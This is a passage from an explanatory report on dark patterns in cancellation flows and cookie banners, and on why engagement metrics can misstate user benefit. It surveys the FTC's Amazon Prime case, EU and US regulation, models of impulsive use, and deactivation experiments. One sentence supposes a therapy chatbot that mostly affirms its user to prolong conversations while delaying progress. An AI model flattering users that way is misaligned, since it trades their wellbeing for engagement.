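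Joining Amazon Prime took one or two clicks, while cancelling took six by the FTC's count, across four pages with fifteen options. Customers first had to find the page for managing their membership and choose to end it. Amazon then showed them the benefits they would lose, and on the next page offered them other ways to pay. On the last page, they had to pick the option that ended the membership from several that didn't. Anyone who stopped partway remained a subscriber. Amazon's staff called the process "Iliad", after Homer's long poem, according to IBTimes UK's *FTC Amazon Prime Lawsuit Settlement*.

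Amazon's documents suggest that some employees knew people were subscribing by mistake. California Insider's *Amazon to Pay $2.5 Billion to Settle FTC Claims* quotes them describing the business of winning subscriptions as "a bit of a shady world" and unwanted sign-ups as "an unspoken cancer". The FTC chose these lines to help its case, and a few blunt remarks don't show what the whole company believed. The FTC's more serious allegation was that Amazon's leaders had slowed or rejected changes that would have made cancelling easier, because the changes would have cost the company money.

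Shortly before the trial, the judge ruled that Amazon had broken the law by taking people's billing details before disclosing Prime's terms. The trial opened on 22 September 2025, and Amazon and the FTC settled on the fourth day. Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion to customers, disclose the terms clearly and get people's express consent, according to Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon Over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025). Some customers qualified for automatic refunds of up to $51, and Amazon had to set up a claims process for more than 30 million others, PBS's *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC allegations* reports. Amazon admitted no wrongdoing and said it works hard to make Prime simple to join and leave. Because of the settlement, no jury decided whether the cancellation process was illegal.

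### Why obstruction improves retention

Business Insider reported in 2022, citing internal documents, that Prime cancellations fell by 14% at one point after Amazon introduced its Iliad cancellation process. On a retention chart, this drop would look the same as one caused by a better product.

Suppose 10,000 people pay $15 a month for a service, and 400 of them start to cancel this month. If they all succeed, monthly churn is 4%. If extra screens make 100 of them give up, churn is 3%, and the company collects another $1,500 next month from people who had tried to leave. In an A/B test with 10,000 subscribers in each group, this reduction would be statistically significant, and it would be correct to conclude that the extra screens caused more people to stay subscribed.

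How much the company gains depends on what those 100 people do next. If they all try again the following month with the same odds, the extra screens delay people who want to leave by only about ten days on average. If they forget about cancelling and become ordinary subscribers again, the average stay rises by a third. The company therefore gains most from obstructing customers who are busy or easily discouraged, or who don't check their bank statements.

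A company's retention rate doesn't show whether customers stayed because the product improved or because cancelling was difficult, but the company usually has records that can help it tell. If 400 people start to cancel and only 300 finish, it can check whether the other 100 kept using the service. Some may have accepted a cheaper plan offered during cancellation and used it happily for years. If most never opened the service again, the cancellation screens probably kept them from leaving.

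### What the law requires

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, people consent to the use of their personal data only if they do so freely, for a specific purpose, knowing what they are agreeing to, and by a clear affirmative act. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. Leaving a pre-ticked box untouched is not an act, and a single button covering ten unrelated purposes isn't specific. The law would also forbid the banner that came out best in Farronato and colleagues' model, because closing a window is not an affirmative act. The regulation leaves the decision to each person, even if many would rather not make it, whereas the model identifies the default that suits most people.

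Few sites complied at first. In a sample of 1,000 notices from August 2018, Utz and colleagues found that 68% showed only a button to agree, 28% offered no choice at all, and 3.2% had visible buttons for both yes and no. Nouwens and colleagues (2020) examined 680 British sites that used the five most popular consent tools. Only 11.8% met three minimum conditions: no boxes were pre-ticked, silence did not count as consent, and refusing was as easy as accepting. For *Circumvention by design* (2020), Soe, Nordberg and colleagues inspected notices from 300 news outlets by hand. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) reports that 297 of them used dark patterns. The rates of problematic design in these studies are much higher than the 11.1% for shops, partly because a person looking at a banner can spot a faint "reject" link that a program searching for text would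 miss.

All three studies are old, and enforcement has changed some designs since. The French data protection authority fined Google €150 million for putting the option to refuse cookies behind an extra click, a case *Cookiescanner* (2023) mentions. Google then added a "reject all" button in Europe. It is easy to check whether refusing takes an extra click, and the experiments suggest that this affects many people's answers.

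The EU's Digital Services Act has a broader ban, which forbids online platforms to design interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise seriously impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. However, the ban applies only to platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, and excludes practices that the GDPR or EU consumer law already covers. It therefore doesn't cover a news site's cookie banner or a fake countdown timer in a shop that sells only its own goods.

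In the United States, the FTC can act against "unfair or deceptive" practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable people about something that matters to their decision. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that people could not reasonably have avoided and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Strahilevitz says in Built In's *How Much Can We Regulate Dark Patterns?* that "unfair" has more "wiggle room". This makes the unfairness test useful against a cancellation process that wears people down but contains no false statements, though it also makes the test harder for companies to predict.

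The FTC sued Amazon under the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010. The act covers "negative options", in which a seller treats a customer's silence as agreement to keep paying. Online sellers using them must disclose the terms before taking payment details, get express informed consent, and provide a simple way to stop the charges, though the act doesn't specify how many clicks a simple method can take.

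### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission published its proposal for the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. The Act would extend the ban on deceptive and manipulative design to every business with an online interface, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for certain widespread infringements.

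The general ban would also cover designs that "materially distort" consumers' economic behaviour. To apply that test, a court has to decide what people would have done otherwise, which raises the problem of the neutral screen again. A regulator could estimate this reasonably well by making the company test its screen against one on which both answers take a single click. The proposal partly avoids the difficulty by listing designs that would always be illegal. Euronews counted ten of them, according to Stanciuc, including false claims of low stock, pre-ticked extras and nagging pop-ups. The Commission could add to the list without new legislation. Sibony and colleagues also note a separate ban on any conduct that undermines compliance with the new digital rules.

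A free trial could become a paid subscription only if the customer actively accepted. Companies would have to send reminders before renewal and let people cancel online in a few clicks. These rules would address both customers forgetting to cancel and companies making it hard to do so.

Industry groups argue that the EU should first enforce the laws it has. According to Peters (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules*, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a lobby group for large technology companies, objects that the proposed act duplicates existing rules and creates a confusing set of overlapping authorities. The German digital industry association Bitkom (2026) also criticises the added bureaucracy and wants more consistent enforcement. The evidence on cookie banners partly supports them, because most sites were breaking existing rules. But better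 enforcement of the Digital Services Act wouldn't affect businesses that the act doesn't cover.

The association also warns that a ban on repeatedly asking people to reconsider a choice could catch reminders to turn on two-step login or review privacy settings. This is a fair criticism of the drafting, because weekly prompts to secure an account and to share contacts can have the same design but differ in who benefits. Lawmakers could exempt security prompts, but companies would then have a reason to describe other prompts as security prompts.

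Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*, also reports objections to the proposed right to switch off addictive features. Kim van Sparrentak, who will negotiate the act for the Greens in the European Parliament, expects the right to become another "stupid cookie banner". Katarina Barley, a Social Democrat, wants the features off by default. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for digital policy, replied that many adults like some of them, such as streaks for exercise or language learning, and that the off switch would have to be very visible.

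Few people will change whichever default lawmakers choose, so the settings will be weak evidence of what users want. If only 5% of users switch autoplay off, we can't conclude that the other 95% want it. Similarly, the 0.1% in the German experiment did not show that everyone else objected to cookies. The Commission would learn more by requiring large services to ask a random sample of users to choose, with no default and both answers equally easy to select.

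### The US cancellation rule

In 2024 the FTC adopted a "click to cancel" rule for all kinds of subscriptions. According to Lerman Senter's *FTC Seeks Public Comment on Potential Update to Negative Option Rule*, it would have required clear disclosure, express consent and a simple way to cancel. A federal appeals court struck it down on procedural grounds in July 2025. That restored a 1973 rule, which covers only plans where a seller announces each shipment and sends it unless the customer objects, as some book clubs did (Kelley Drye, *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding*).

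The FTC restarted its rulemaking in March 2026 by requesting public comments. According to Regulatory Oversight's *FTC Revives Negative Option Rulemaking* (2026), the agency offered no draft text and asked whether a new rule was necessary. Comments closed in April, and it can now propose a rule or drop the idea. Meanwhile, it can still bring cases like the one against Amazon under older laws. Williams's *Why 'Click-To-Cancel' Rules Are Popping Up Across The US* (2026) describes how states and cities have also been passing their own rules. New York City did so in July, according to Bode's *click to cancel*.

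Automatic renewal has real advantages. Greenberg Traurig's *FTC Seeks Comment on Potential Updates to Negative Option Rule* quotes a statement by Christopher Mufarrige, who heads the FTC's consumer protection bureau, that it can lower transaction costs and prevent interruptions in service. Few people would want to approve their phone contract every month. A rule that made leaving as easy as joining would preserve those advantages. It would also make retention more informative, because a subscriber who gets a reminder and could leave with one click, but stays, gives better evidence of wanting the service than one who would have to get through a long cancellation process like Amazon's "Iliad".

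## Why use can rise while benefit falls: a model

Leaving a video feed takes one tap, but people may still watch for longer than they meant to, much as a party guest may eat more potato chips than he wanted. Kleinberg and colleagues model a company that wants only to make its users as well off as possible but can observe only how long they stay.

### Two parts of one user

A user watches items one after another, and two parts of her share control. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item in front of her. System 2 deliberates and thinks ahead. The names come from psychology, but here they only label two sets of wishes. If an item appeals to system 1, she goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to stop. If it doesn't, system 2 decides whether she stays. System 2 also decides whether she opens the app at all, taking into account the items she will watch on impulse.

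Four numbers describe her situation.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *p* | Moreishness | The chance that an item appeals to system 1, so that she watches another automatically |
| *q* | Span | The chance, after each item, that system 2 is still interested |
| *v* | Value | The average benefit of an item while system 2 is interested |
| *W* | Outside option | What she would have gained by spending the same time on something else |

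The company changes *p*, *q* and *v* whenever it changes the content, but it can't see any of them. Benefit here means considered preference, because only system 2's gains count towards it.

### Expected use and expected benefit

A visit has two stages. In the first, system 2 is interested. She watches an expected 1/(1 − *q*) items in this stage, by the same sum that gave the length of a run of active days. Each item brings her *v*, and she gives up *W* to watch it. Impulse makes no difference yet, because system 2 would choose to continue anyway.

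In the second stage system 2 has had enough, but she can leave only when an item fails to appeal to system 1. She watches one more item with probability *p*, two more with probability *p*², and so on, which adds up to *p*/(1 − *p*) items. These bring her nothing and still cost her *W* each. Adding the two stages gives:

expected use = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

expected benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

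If the expected benefit is negative, system 2 keeps her away from the app, and both use and benefit are zero.

Suppose one feed shows cookery videos and another shows pranks. In both, *v* is 3, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.8, so she wants five items and gains 2 from each, or 10 in total. Moreishness is 0.5 for cookery and 0.8 for pranks, so on average she also watches one unwanted cookery video or four unwanted pranks. In total, she watches six cookery videos for a benefit of 9, or nine pranks for a benefit of 6. Her use is 50% higher with the pranks, but her benefit is a third lower.

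### Two changes with the same lift

Suppose two teams try to improve the prank feed. One finds more varied pranks, which raises the span from 0.8 to 0.9. The other ends each clip on a cliffhanger, which raises the moreishness from 0.8 to 0.9.

| Version of the prank feed | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Total use | Benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 5 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| More variety | 10 | 4 | 14 | 16 |
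| Cliffhangers | 5 | 9 | 14 | 1 |

An A/B test of session length would show a 56% lift for both changes, even though one nearly tripled the user's benefit and the other removed most of it. A larger sample wouldn't distinguish them, because the test already measures use correctly.

If the second team raises moreishness slightly further, to 0.91, the expected benefit drops below zero and she stops opening the app. The company would see sessions grow to almost 15 items and then disappear. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to going "cold turkey". They prove that when only moreishness changes, the feed with the most use gives the user no benefit.

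Making a feed more moreish isn't always bad, because people may be glad to have seen the content that grabs them. Suppose that in a third feed the value rises with moreishness, so that *v* = 3 + *p*, while *q* stays at 0.8. Benefit rises from 10 when *p* is zero to about 11.5 when *p* is 0.55, then falls back to 10 at 0.8 and reaches zero near 0.94. Use rises throughout, from 5 items to almost 20. Increasing moreishness can therefore help the user at first and harm her later, and the company can't see this shift in its usage chart because use keeps rising.

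Whether use and benefit rise together therefore depends on which properties of the content change. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the feed with the most use differs from the feed with the most benefit, the feed with the most use either is more moreish or has a longer span and a lower value. The latter can happen without impulse. Their example is someone looking for a tutorial who finds a string of confusing videos instead of one clear one. Suppose the clear tutorials take two videos with a value of 6 each, and the confusing ones take ten with a value of 1.5 each. With *W* at 1 and no moreishness, use rises from 2 to 10 while benefit falls from 10 to 5.

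The model also gives a result that favours the industry. If nothing on offer is very moreish and everything has about the same value, maximising use reduces the user's benefit only slightly. For example, if *p* never exceeds 0.05, *v* is always within 0.1 of 3, and sessions on the best feed last five items, the user loses at most about 1.2 out of a benefit of roughly 10. A company whose content fits that description can reasonably aim for engagement, but it can't establish from session lengths that its content fits.

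### What a well-meaning company can do

Even a charity offering a browser extension that reorders people's feeds would have this problem if it relied on what they watched. To tell moreishness from value, the company needs a kind of evidence that each affects differently.

The number of people who visit is one such piece of evidence. Suppose half of the prank feed's 100 users have an outside option worth 1 and half have one worth 1.2, perhaps because they are busier. All of them use the original feed, and they watch 900 items in total. After the cliffhangers are added, the busier half would lose 1.8 per visit, so they stop coming. The remaining 50 users watch 14 items each, or 700 in total. Average session length has risen by 56% even though total viewing has fallen by 22%.

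The model supports the view that return visits are better evidence of benefit than time spent. In the model, anyone who keeps coming back expects some benefit, though it may be close to nothing. But this follows only because the model assumes that system 2 decides whether to open the app. In practice, a notification or a link from a friend can bring someone in before she has thought about it.

A company could also ask people how they feel after sessions of different lengths, even if few answer. Kleinberg and colleagues show that if moreishness exceeds span, sessions beyond some length leave people worse off, because impulse is what prolongs most very long sessions. If span is greater, sufficiently long sessions leave people better off. The company could also suggest a break during a session and see how many people leave, since those who were still interested would mostly carry on. If turning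 off autoplay cuts viewing of celebrity gossip much more than science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish.

The number of recommendations also matters, because each preview is another chance to catch system 1. If each has a 10% chance, at least one of three will succeed 27% of the time, and at least one of ten 65% of the time. More choice also lets system 2 find something better. A company that chooses the number by maximising use will tend to offer more than is best for the user, although the three researchers also construct a case where it offers too few.

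These results are theoretical. The model treats items as independent and the user's tastes as fixed, and it leaves out habits that build up over months. Field experiments would have to establish how common such self-control problems are.

### Anchoring on one trusted signal

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, tried to estimate value from ordinary usage data at Twitter. They studied notifications chosen by an algorithm, such as "User A just tweeted after a long time". Users could click on them, reply, linger on the tweet or do several other things, and it wasn't obvious how strongly each action indicated value. The researchers therefore picked one action whose meaning they thought they knew, which they call an anchor. They assumed that nobody who valued a notification would press "See less often" on it.

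A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the anchor helps. Suppose people press the button on 2% of the notifications they don't value and on none of those they do. If they press it on 1% of the notifications they click, then half of the notifications they click are ones they don't value. If they press it on 0.2% of those they reply to, the share is only a tenth. So the company can estimate how often people value the notifications they click or reply to without asking them.

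Milli and colleagues assume three things about the anchor. It carries information about value whatever else the person did. It comes last, so no other action depends on it. And once someone has pressed the button, it means the same thing whether or not they opened the notification first. The researchers also have to draw a diagram of which actions lead to which, and the results depend heavily on it. One version left out the link between clicking and rejecting, although people often click to find out what a notification is before they reject it. In that version, a click lowered the estimated chance that the person valued the notification from 50% to 32%. When the diagram included the link, a click raised the chance to 65%, a reply to 93% and lingering for more than 12 seconds to 95%.

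The starting figures are assumptions as well. Milli and colleagues assumed that people valued none of the notifications Twitter had sent at random and half of those its algorithm had selected, and that people who valued a notification behaved the same way in both sets. They acknowledge that this can go wrong. If the algorithm had learned to pick notifications that attract clicks, people would click more on the selected ones for reasons unrelated to value, and the method could wrongly count some of those clicks as benefit.

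The choice of anchor is harder to defend for moreish content. Someone who watches pranks until two in the morning and regrets it may never press "See less often", because no single clip annoys her. The method would treat her long viewing as a sign of value. Milli and colleagues rejected a positive anchor, Twitter's "Favorite" button, because people also used it to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation.

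They checked whether the estimates looked sensible, for example whether a reply counted for more than a click, but didn't compare them with what users said they valued. That comparison would be a much stronger test, and especially useful for replies, since people also reply when they are angry.

### Inferring benefit from the timing of returns

*System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Meta, looks at when people come back instead of what they do during a visit. It proposes that a session that merely gratified an impulse may bring someone back soon, but this effect fades quickly, whereas the effect of a useful session lasts longer.

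They describe visits with a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event temporarily makes further events more likely. Seismologists use the same kind of model for aftershocks. A person's rate of visits at any moment is:

visit rate = base rate + the sum, over past sessions, of (impulse effect + utility effect)

Both effects shrink exponentially with time, but the impulse effect shrinks faster, at four times the rate in most of the paper's simulations. If the unit of time is a day, about 2% of the impulse effect remains after one day, compared with 37% of the utility effect. Return visits after a prank session might then cluster within a few hours, while those after a cookery session would spread over several days. By comparing sessions with different content, the method estimates each person's utility tastes and impulsive tastes separately. The company can then base its recommendations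 on the utility tastes alone.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that the two effects can be separated with enough data if they fade at different speeds, the person sees sufficiently varied content, and what they see doesn't depend on when they visited before. Real feeds often don't meet the last condition because they respond to each visit. In the simulations, the estimates of people's tastes were very inaccurate when the two effects faded at the same speed.

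The researchers tested the method only on artificial data generated from the model, so the tests show that the method works if the model is right, but not whether the model is right about people. The method also needs a lot of data. The test that varied the fading speeds used about a million sessions for a single simulated user, and someone who opened an app ten times a day would take 280 years to produce that many. The researchers suggest pooling data from similar users, which would make the method more practical but requires knowing whose tastes are similar.

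Habit is the most serious difficulty. Agarwal and colleagues say that they do not model long-term addictive behaviour, in which people may return regardless of their experience. If a commuter opens an app on the bus every morning whatever it showed him the day before, the base rate can account for those visits, so they need not distort the estimates much. But certain content, such as a daily serial or a Duolingo streak, might build the habit. The content's effect on return visits can then last for months, and the method would count that effect as utility.

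The method can also miss benefit when people have little reason to return. Someone who learns to tie a bow tie from a one-minute video doesn't need another, and people return to a good tax program once a year. The researchers reply that studies have found a positive correlation between utility and long-term retention, so the method should at least be a better guide than engagement. That is plausible for a video service that people use several times a week, but less so for products that try to build habits or solve a problem once.

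### What users and recommendations can do about temptation

*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) later examined whether users can correct the algorithm themselves. In its model, system 2 decides whether to start an item and system 1 decides how long to continue. The user can refuse tempting items so that the algorithm learns to offer better ones, but she gives up some enjoyment each time.

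Suppose the better item is worth 10 to a user and the tempting one 8, and the algorithm shows the tempting one by default because so many other people like it. Shirali proves that refusing the tempting item benefits her only if she looks more than 10/(10 − 8), or five, recommendations ahead. If the tempting item is worth 9, she has to look more than ten ahead. A less patient user accepts the tempting items, and the algorithm keeps showing them.

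A "not interested" button can reduce the burden, even if pressing it is a slight nuisance. If the nuisance is set at 1 and the tempting item holds her attention twice as long as the better one, the threshold falls from 5 recommendations to 3.5. Shirali also applies the model to chatbots. A therapy chatbot that mostly affirms what its user says may prolong conversations while delaying progress. The user's interests are fixed in the model, so it can't represent an assistant that changes what its user wants.

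*Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) models what a company should recommend if it knows which items are good for people. Recommending those items may fail, because people can ignore them. For example, one of the three researchers once ordered a DVD of *Lawrence of Arabia*, a film of nearly four hours, and returned it unwatched four months later. In the model, each item has some "enrichment" and some "temptation", and people choose by a weighted mixture of the two. The best recommendation then depends on what the person would do otherwise. Someone about to gamble online might benefit from a popular science show tempting enough to compete, while a student about to revise for an exam might be better off with something dull or no recommendation.

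Anwar and colleagues estimate enrichment and temptation by comparing ratings with choices, assuming that people reflect more when they rate an item than when they choose it. Their method gave people more enrichment than recommendations based on ratings or clicks alone, both in a simulation and in a test using real film ratings. But the film data did not record which options people had chosen from, so the researchers simulated the choices. They also assumed that temptation did not affect the ratings. A company would have to test that assumption, since people may rate a show highly because they found it hard to stop watching.

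### Is the deliberating part the real person?

Kleinberg and colleagues treat system 2's preferences as the person's actual ones. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026), a general theory of choice, makes a similar assumption. In its model, system 1 chooses by default, and system 2 always picks the option with the highest utility when it intervenes, so deliberation cannot be mistaken. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) describes clicks and views as coming disproportionately from fast, emotional reactions. If so, platforms learn mostly about system 1, which these theories discount.

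A critic can object that nobody has shown why the deliberating part should take priority. A nurse who planned to spend the evening on an online course but watched prank videos instead may have needed the rest. Her plan may have come from guilt, or from other people's ideas of a well-spent evening. Similarly, the viewer who left the DVD unwatched may never have wanted to see a four-hour film, and only liked the idea of being someone who did.

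In the example of the two feeds, the objection depends on the weight, *k*, that should be given to her enjoyment of an item after system 2 has had enough. Kleinberg and colleagues in effect set *k* at zero. With *k* included, the cookery feed is worth 9 + *k* and the prank feed 6 + 4*k*, so the prank feed is better if *k* is more than 1, that is, if the extra pranks are worth more to her than whatever she would have done instead.

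The problem of inference remains whichever part is the real one. Anwar and colleagues, for instance, don't commit to a theory of inner selves. Enrichment in their model can be long-term benefit, stated preference or anything else that people genuinely want more of. A company that thought *k* should be 0.5 still couldn't tell from a 14-item session whether the user had wanted ten of those items or five. The confusing tutorials also waste the time of users who have no inner conflict.

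This reply defends the claim that use can be a misleading measure of benefit, but not any particular estimate of how much people lose, because that depends on *k*. Users can supply some evidence about *k*. Someone who sets a break reminder in the afternoon for that night has decided which part of her should prevail then. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that if more people add such reminders as a company raises engagement, the company should suspect that it is lowering their benefit.

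## Field experiments that compare use with benefit

The theory of inconsistent preferences explains how unwanted use could arise, but measuring how much of it there is requires experiments on real users. The simplest experiments offer people money to stop using a product.

### What people must be paid to leave

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2023), in *The Digital Welfare of Nations*, offered 39,717 Facebook users in 13 countries a payment to stop using Facebook for a month. Each person got one offer, set at random between $5 and $100. Participants knew the researchers might select them and carry out their choice, which gave them a reason to answer truthfully. Of those offered $5, 81% refused, and of those offered $100, 24% refused. The median user would have wanted about $31, with country medians ranging from $11 in Romania to $57 in Norway.

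This is good evidence that most users get something from Facebook, because they kept it when they had a real chance of being paid to leave. It also shows a weakness in counting active users. About one in five would have left for $5, but they count the same in monthly user figures as the quarter who wouldn't leave for $100.

In a separate task, people chose the most and least valuable items from lists of services and cash amounts. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Facebook's price as a benchmark to estimate that ten digital services were worth $2.52 trillion a year to Facebook users in the 13 countries, or about 6% of the countries' combined GDP. People on lower incomes gained more relative to what they earned. Four of the eight researchers worked for Meta, and a fifth had worked there during the research.

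A later study by an academic team that includes Avinash Collis, one of the same researchers, also found high values. *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (Aral, Benzell and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 19,923 American users and estimated that the average user would want $101 to give up Facebook for a month, $91 for Instagram, $87 for LinkedIn and $78 for X. A minority asking for large sums can pull up these averages, so they aren't directly comparable with the $31 median. People who spent more time on a platform also valued it more, which is probably the most direct support in these experiments for the view that use reflects value.

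But it compares different people, whereas a product team wants to know what happens when the same person uses the app more. Suppose someone spends an hour a day on Facebook and would want $50 to leave for a month. The first twenty minutes each day, when she reads family news and checks on events, might be worth $60 a month to her, and the other forty might leave her $10 worse off. Asking her price for leaving measures only the $50 total. If the company adds ten minutes a day that she would rather not spend, that price could stay well above zero.

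### How people feel after they leave

*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised experiment in which people deactivated Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. They spent less time online and more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They knew less about the news but were less politically polarised. Their self-reported well-being rose by about 0.09 standard deviations.

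After the experiment, participants used Facebook much less and wanted less money to give it up again. Chicago Policy Review's *Are We Better Off with Less Social Media?* reports that the amount they wanted fell by 14%, which would lower a price of $100 only to $86. People may have overestimated how much they would miss Facebook, or the habit may have weakened while they were away. In an early summary of the study, Allcott and Braghieri judged that any such bias was probably minor compared with the large value people got from Facebook.

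Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues then ran a much larger study before the 2020 presidential election, reported in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025). They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. A randomly chosen 27% could earn $150 by staying off it for six weeks. The rest could earn $25 by staying off for only the first week, so everyone experienced deactivation and the groups differed by five weeks of it.

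After the election, both groups reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks. Leaving Facebook improved the combined score by 0.060 standard deviations, enough to move a typical user from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041, which was not statistically significant after the researchers allowed for the number of outcomes they had tested. The average change across the two platforms and three questions was equivalent to about 4% of people answering "often" instead of "sometimes" when asked how often they felt happy. The effect of leaving Instagram was largest among women aged 18 to 24, at 0.111, but the researchers hadn't planned that comparison.

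Phone records from some participants help explain why the effects were small. People who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on it, but their total app use fell by only 9 minutes because they moved to other apps. Those who left Instagram didn't measurably reduce their total app use. The study therefore mostly compares Facebook and Instagram with other apps such as TikTok and YouTube, and it can't show what would happen if people put their phones down.

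The experiment also left out the people who valued the platforms most, since only those willing to leave for $25 a week could join. Less than 1% of the users invited took part. Several of the researchers worked for Meta, though the academics had the final say over the analysis and Meta could not block publication.

Both deactivation studies found that people felt slightly better without a service that they wanted money to give up. These findings are compatible if people use Facebook for more than feeling good. Someone may follow the news because she thinks she should, even though it upsets her. If she leaves Facebook, her mood score may improve, but it won't measure any loss of knowledge. The people who left in 2018 did lose some knowledge of the news.

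### Limits that people set for themselves

Researchers can measure considered preference more directly by letting people decide today how long they may use an app tomorrow. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song ran an experiment in 2020 with 1,933 American adults, reported in *Digital addiction* (2026). Participants installed a program that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

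Some participants could also use the program to set a daily limit for each app, starting the next day. The limits were optional, but 89% of this group set them, and the group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, compared with the control group. The reduction lasted throughout the 12 weeks. On average, people would have paid $4.20 to keep the limits for another three weeks. Someone who always stopped when she meant to would have no reason to pay for them.

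In another part of the experiment, the researchers paid people $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. Six weeks after the payments ended, they still used the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group, which suggests that some use is habit formed by earlier use.

Allcott and colleagues then used the results to estimate an economic model of how people choose. They concluded that without self-control problems, which habit makes worse, people would use these apps 48 minutes less a day, a reduction of 31%. That estimate depends on the model's assumptions, whereas the experiment measured the 16% directly. The true figure could well be higher than 16%, because some participants could override their limits immediately, so the limits did not remove temptation completely.

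The effect of self-control problems also varied widely, adding less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. A feature that adds 10 minutes to average use might therefore add almost nothing for most people and an hour for those who already want to cut down.

The estimated cost of this overuse is low, at $4.62 per person over three weeks. An extra 48 minutes a day adds up to about 17 hours over that period, so each excess hour cost the user less than 30 cents. On this estimate, people got almost as much from the extra time as from whatever they gave up for it. The unwanted pranks in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, by contrast, bring the user nothing. Across all American social media users, the loss adds up to about $20 billion a year. Allcott and colleagues cite estimates that single platforms provide between $50 billion and over $300 billion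 of value a year, so people can overuse a platform and still be much better off for having it.

The 31% is a rough estimate. The participants were recruited through Facebook advertisements, and the researchers guided them through setting limits that matched their own ideal use, which most phone owners never do. The experiment took place during the pandemic, before short videos spread to most platforms. The estimate rose when the researchers weighted the sample to resemble the US population.

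### Quitting alone and quitting together

The payment experiments measure how much money one person would want for leaving a platform while everyone else stays. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked American college students about this and two other situations. Their main analysis covers 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users, surveyed in the summer of 2023.

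| What happens for four weeks | Average TikTok user | Average Instagram user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The student leaves and others stay | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| The student leaves after the researchers ask all other participating students at the university to leave too | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| All participating students leave, including this one | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The average TikTok user would be $55 worse off if she alone left the platform, which is the usual measure of its value to her. But she is $24 worse off than she would be if nobody on her campus used it. Being the only one without TikTok is therefore $79 worse for her than nobody having it. She keeps using TikTok mainly to avoid that loss, so her use is evidence that she prefers being on it to being left out, but not that she is glad it exists.

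Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. People can be caught in it without having a self-control problem. A perfectly disciplined student would make the same choice, and screen-time limits wouldn't help her.

The platforms also make students who don't use them worse off, and a company's engagement data can't record this loss because those students have no accounts. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) report that 83% of non-users would pay something for a campus-wide break from TikTok, and 56% for one from Instagram. When they asked users who wanted the platform gone why they stayed, the most common answer was fear of missing out.

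To check that students weren't just expressing dislike of technology companies, the researchers put the same questions to 272 users of navigation apps such as Google Maps. These students valued the apps even when the alternative was for all participating students to lose them, and only 5% of respondents said they would prefer a world without them.

The size of the trap is less certain than its existence. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users who started the survey agreed to take part in a deactivation study. Those who declined probably valued the platforms more, although 39% of the Instagram users who declined still said they would prefer a world without Instagram. The collective break would go ahead only if the researchers recruited more than two thirds of a university's students, and participants in the Instagram survey thought the chance of this was about 45%. Students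 who thought it more likely were willing to pay more for the break, so doubt about whether it would happen doesn't seem to have created the result.

Some students may also have wanted a shared four-week break from TikTok without wanting the app abolished. Among TikTok users, 60% would have paid for everyone to take the break, but only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without the app. Among Instagram users, 46% would have paid for everyone to take a break from Instagram, and 57% said they would prefer a world without it.

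*Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) used choices with real payments attached to compare a possible US ban on TikTok with one person leaving alone. People valued other social apps substantially more if everyone had to leave TikTok than if they left alone. This supports the idea that people's choices depend on which platforms others use. It also suggests that getting rid of one platform might leave people trapped on another.

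### What Twitter's ranking showed and what people wanted

All of these studies vary whether people have an app, or how long they use it. Most engagement teams work on something narrower, such as the order of posts. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied the order of posts in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked whether the person wanted to see more tweets like each one.

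Twitter's own A/B tests had already found that people spent more time on the site with the ranking than with the newest-first order. In the audit, people rated the ranked tweets 0.06 standard deviations higher overall, but they rated the political tweets chosen by the ranking 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the newest-first set. The ranked tweets expressed more anger and hostility to the other political side, and made readers feel angrier, though also somewhat happier.

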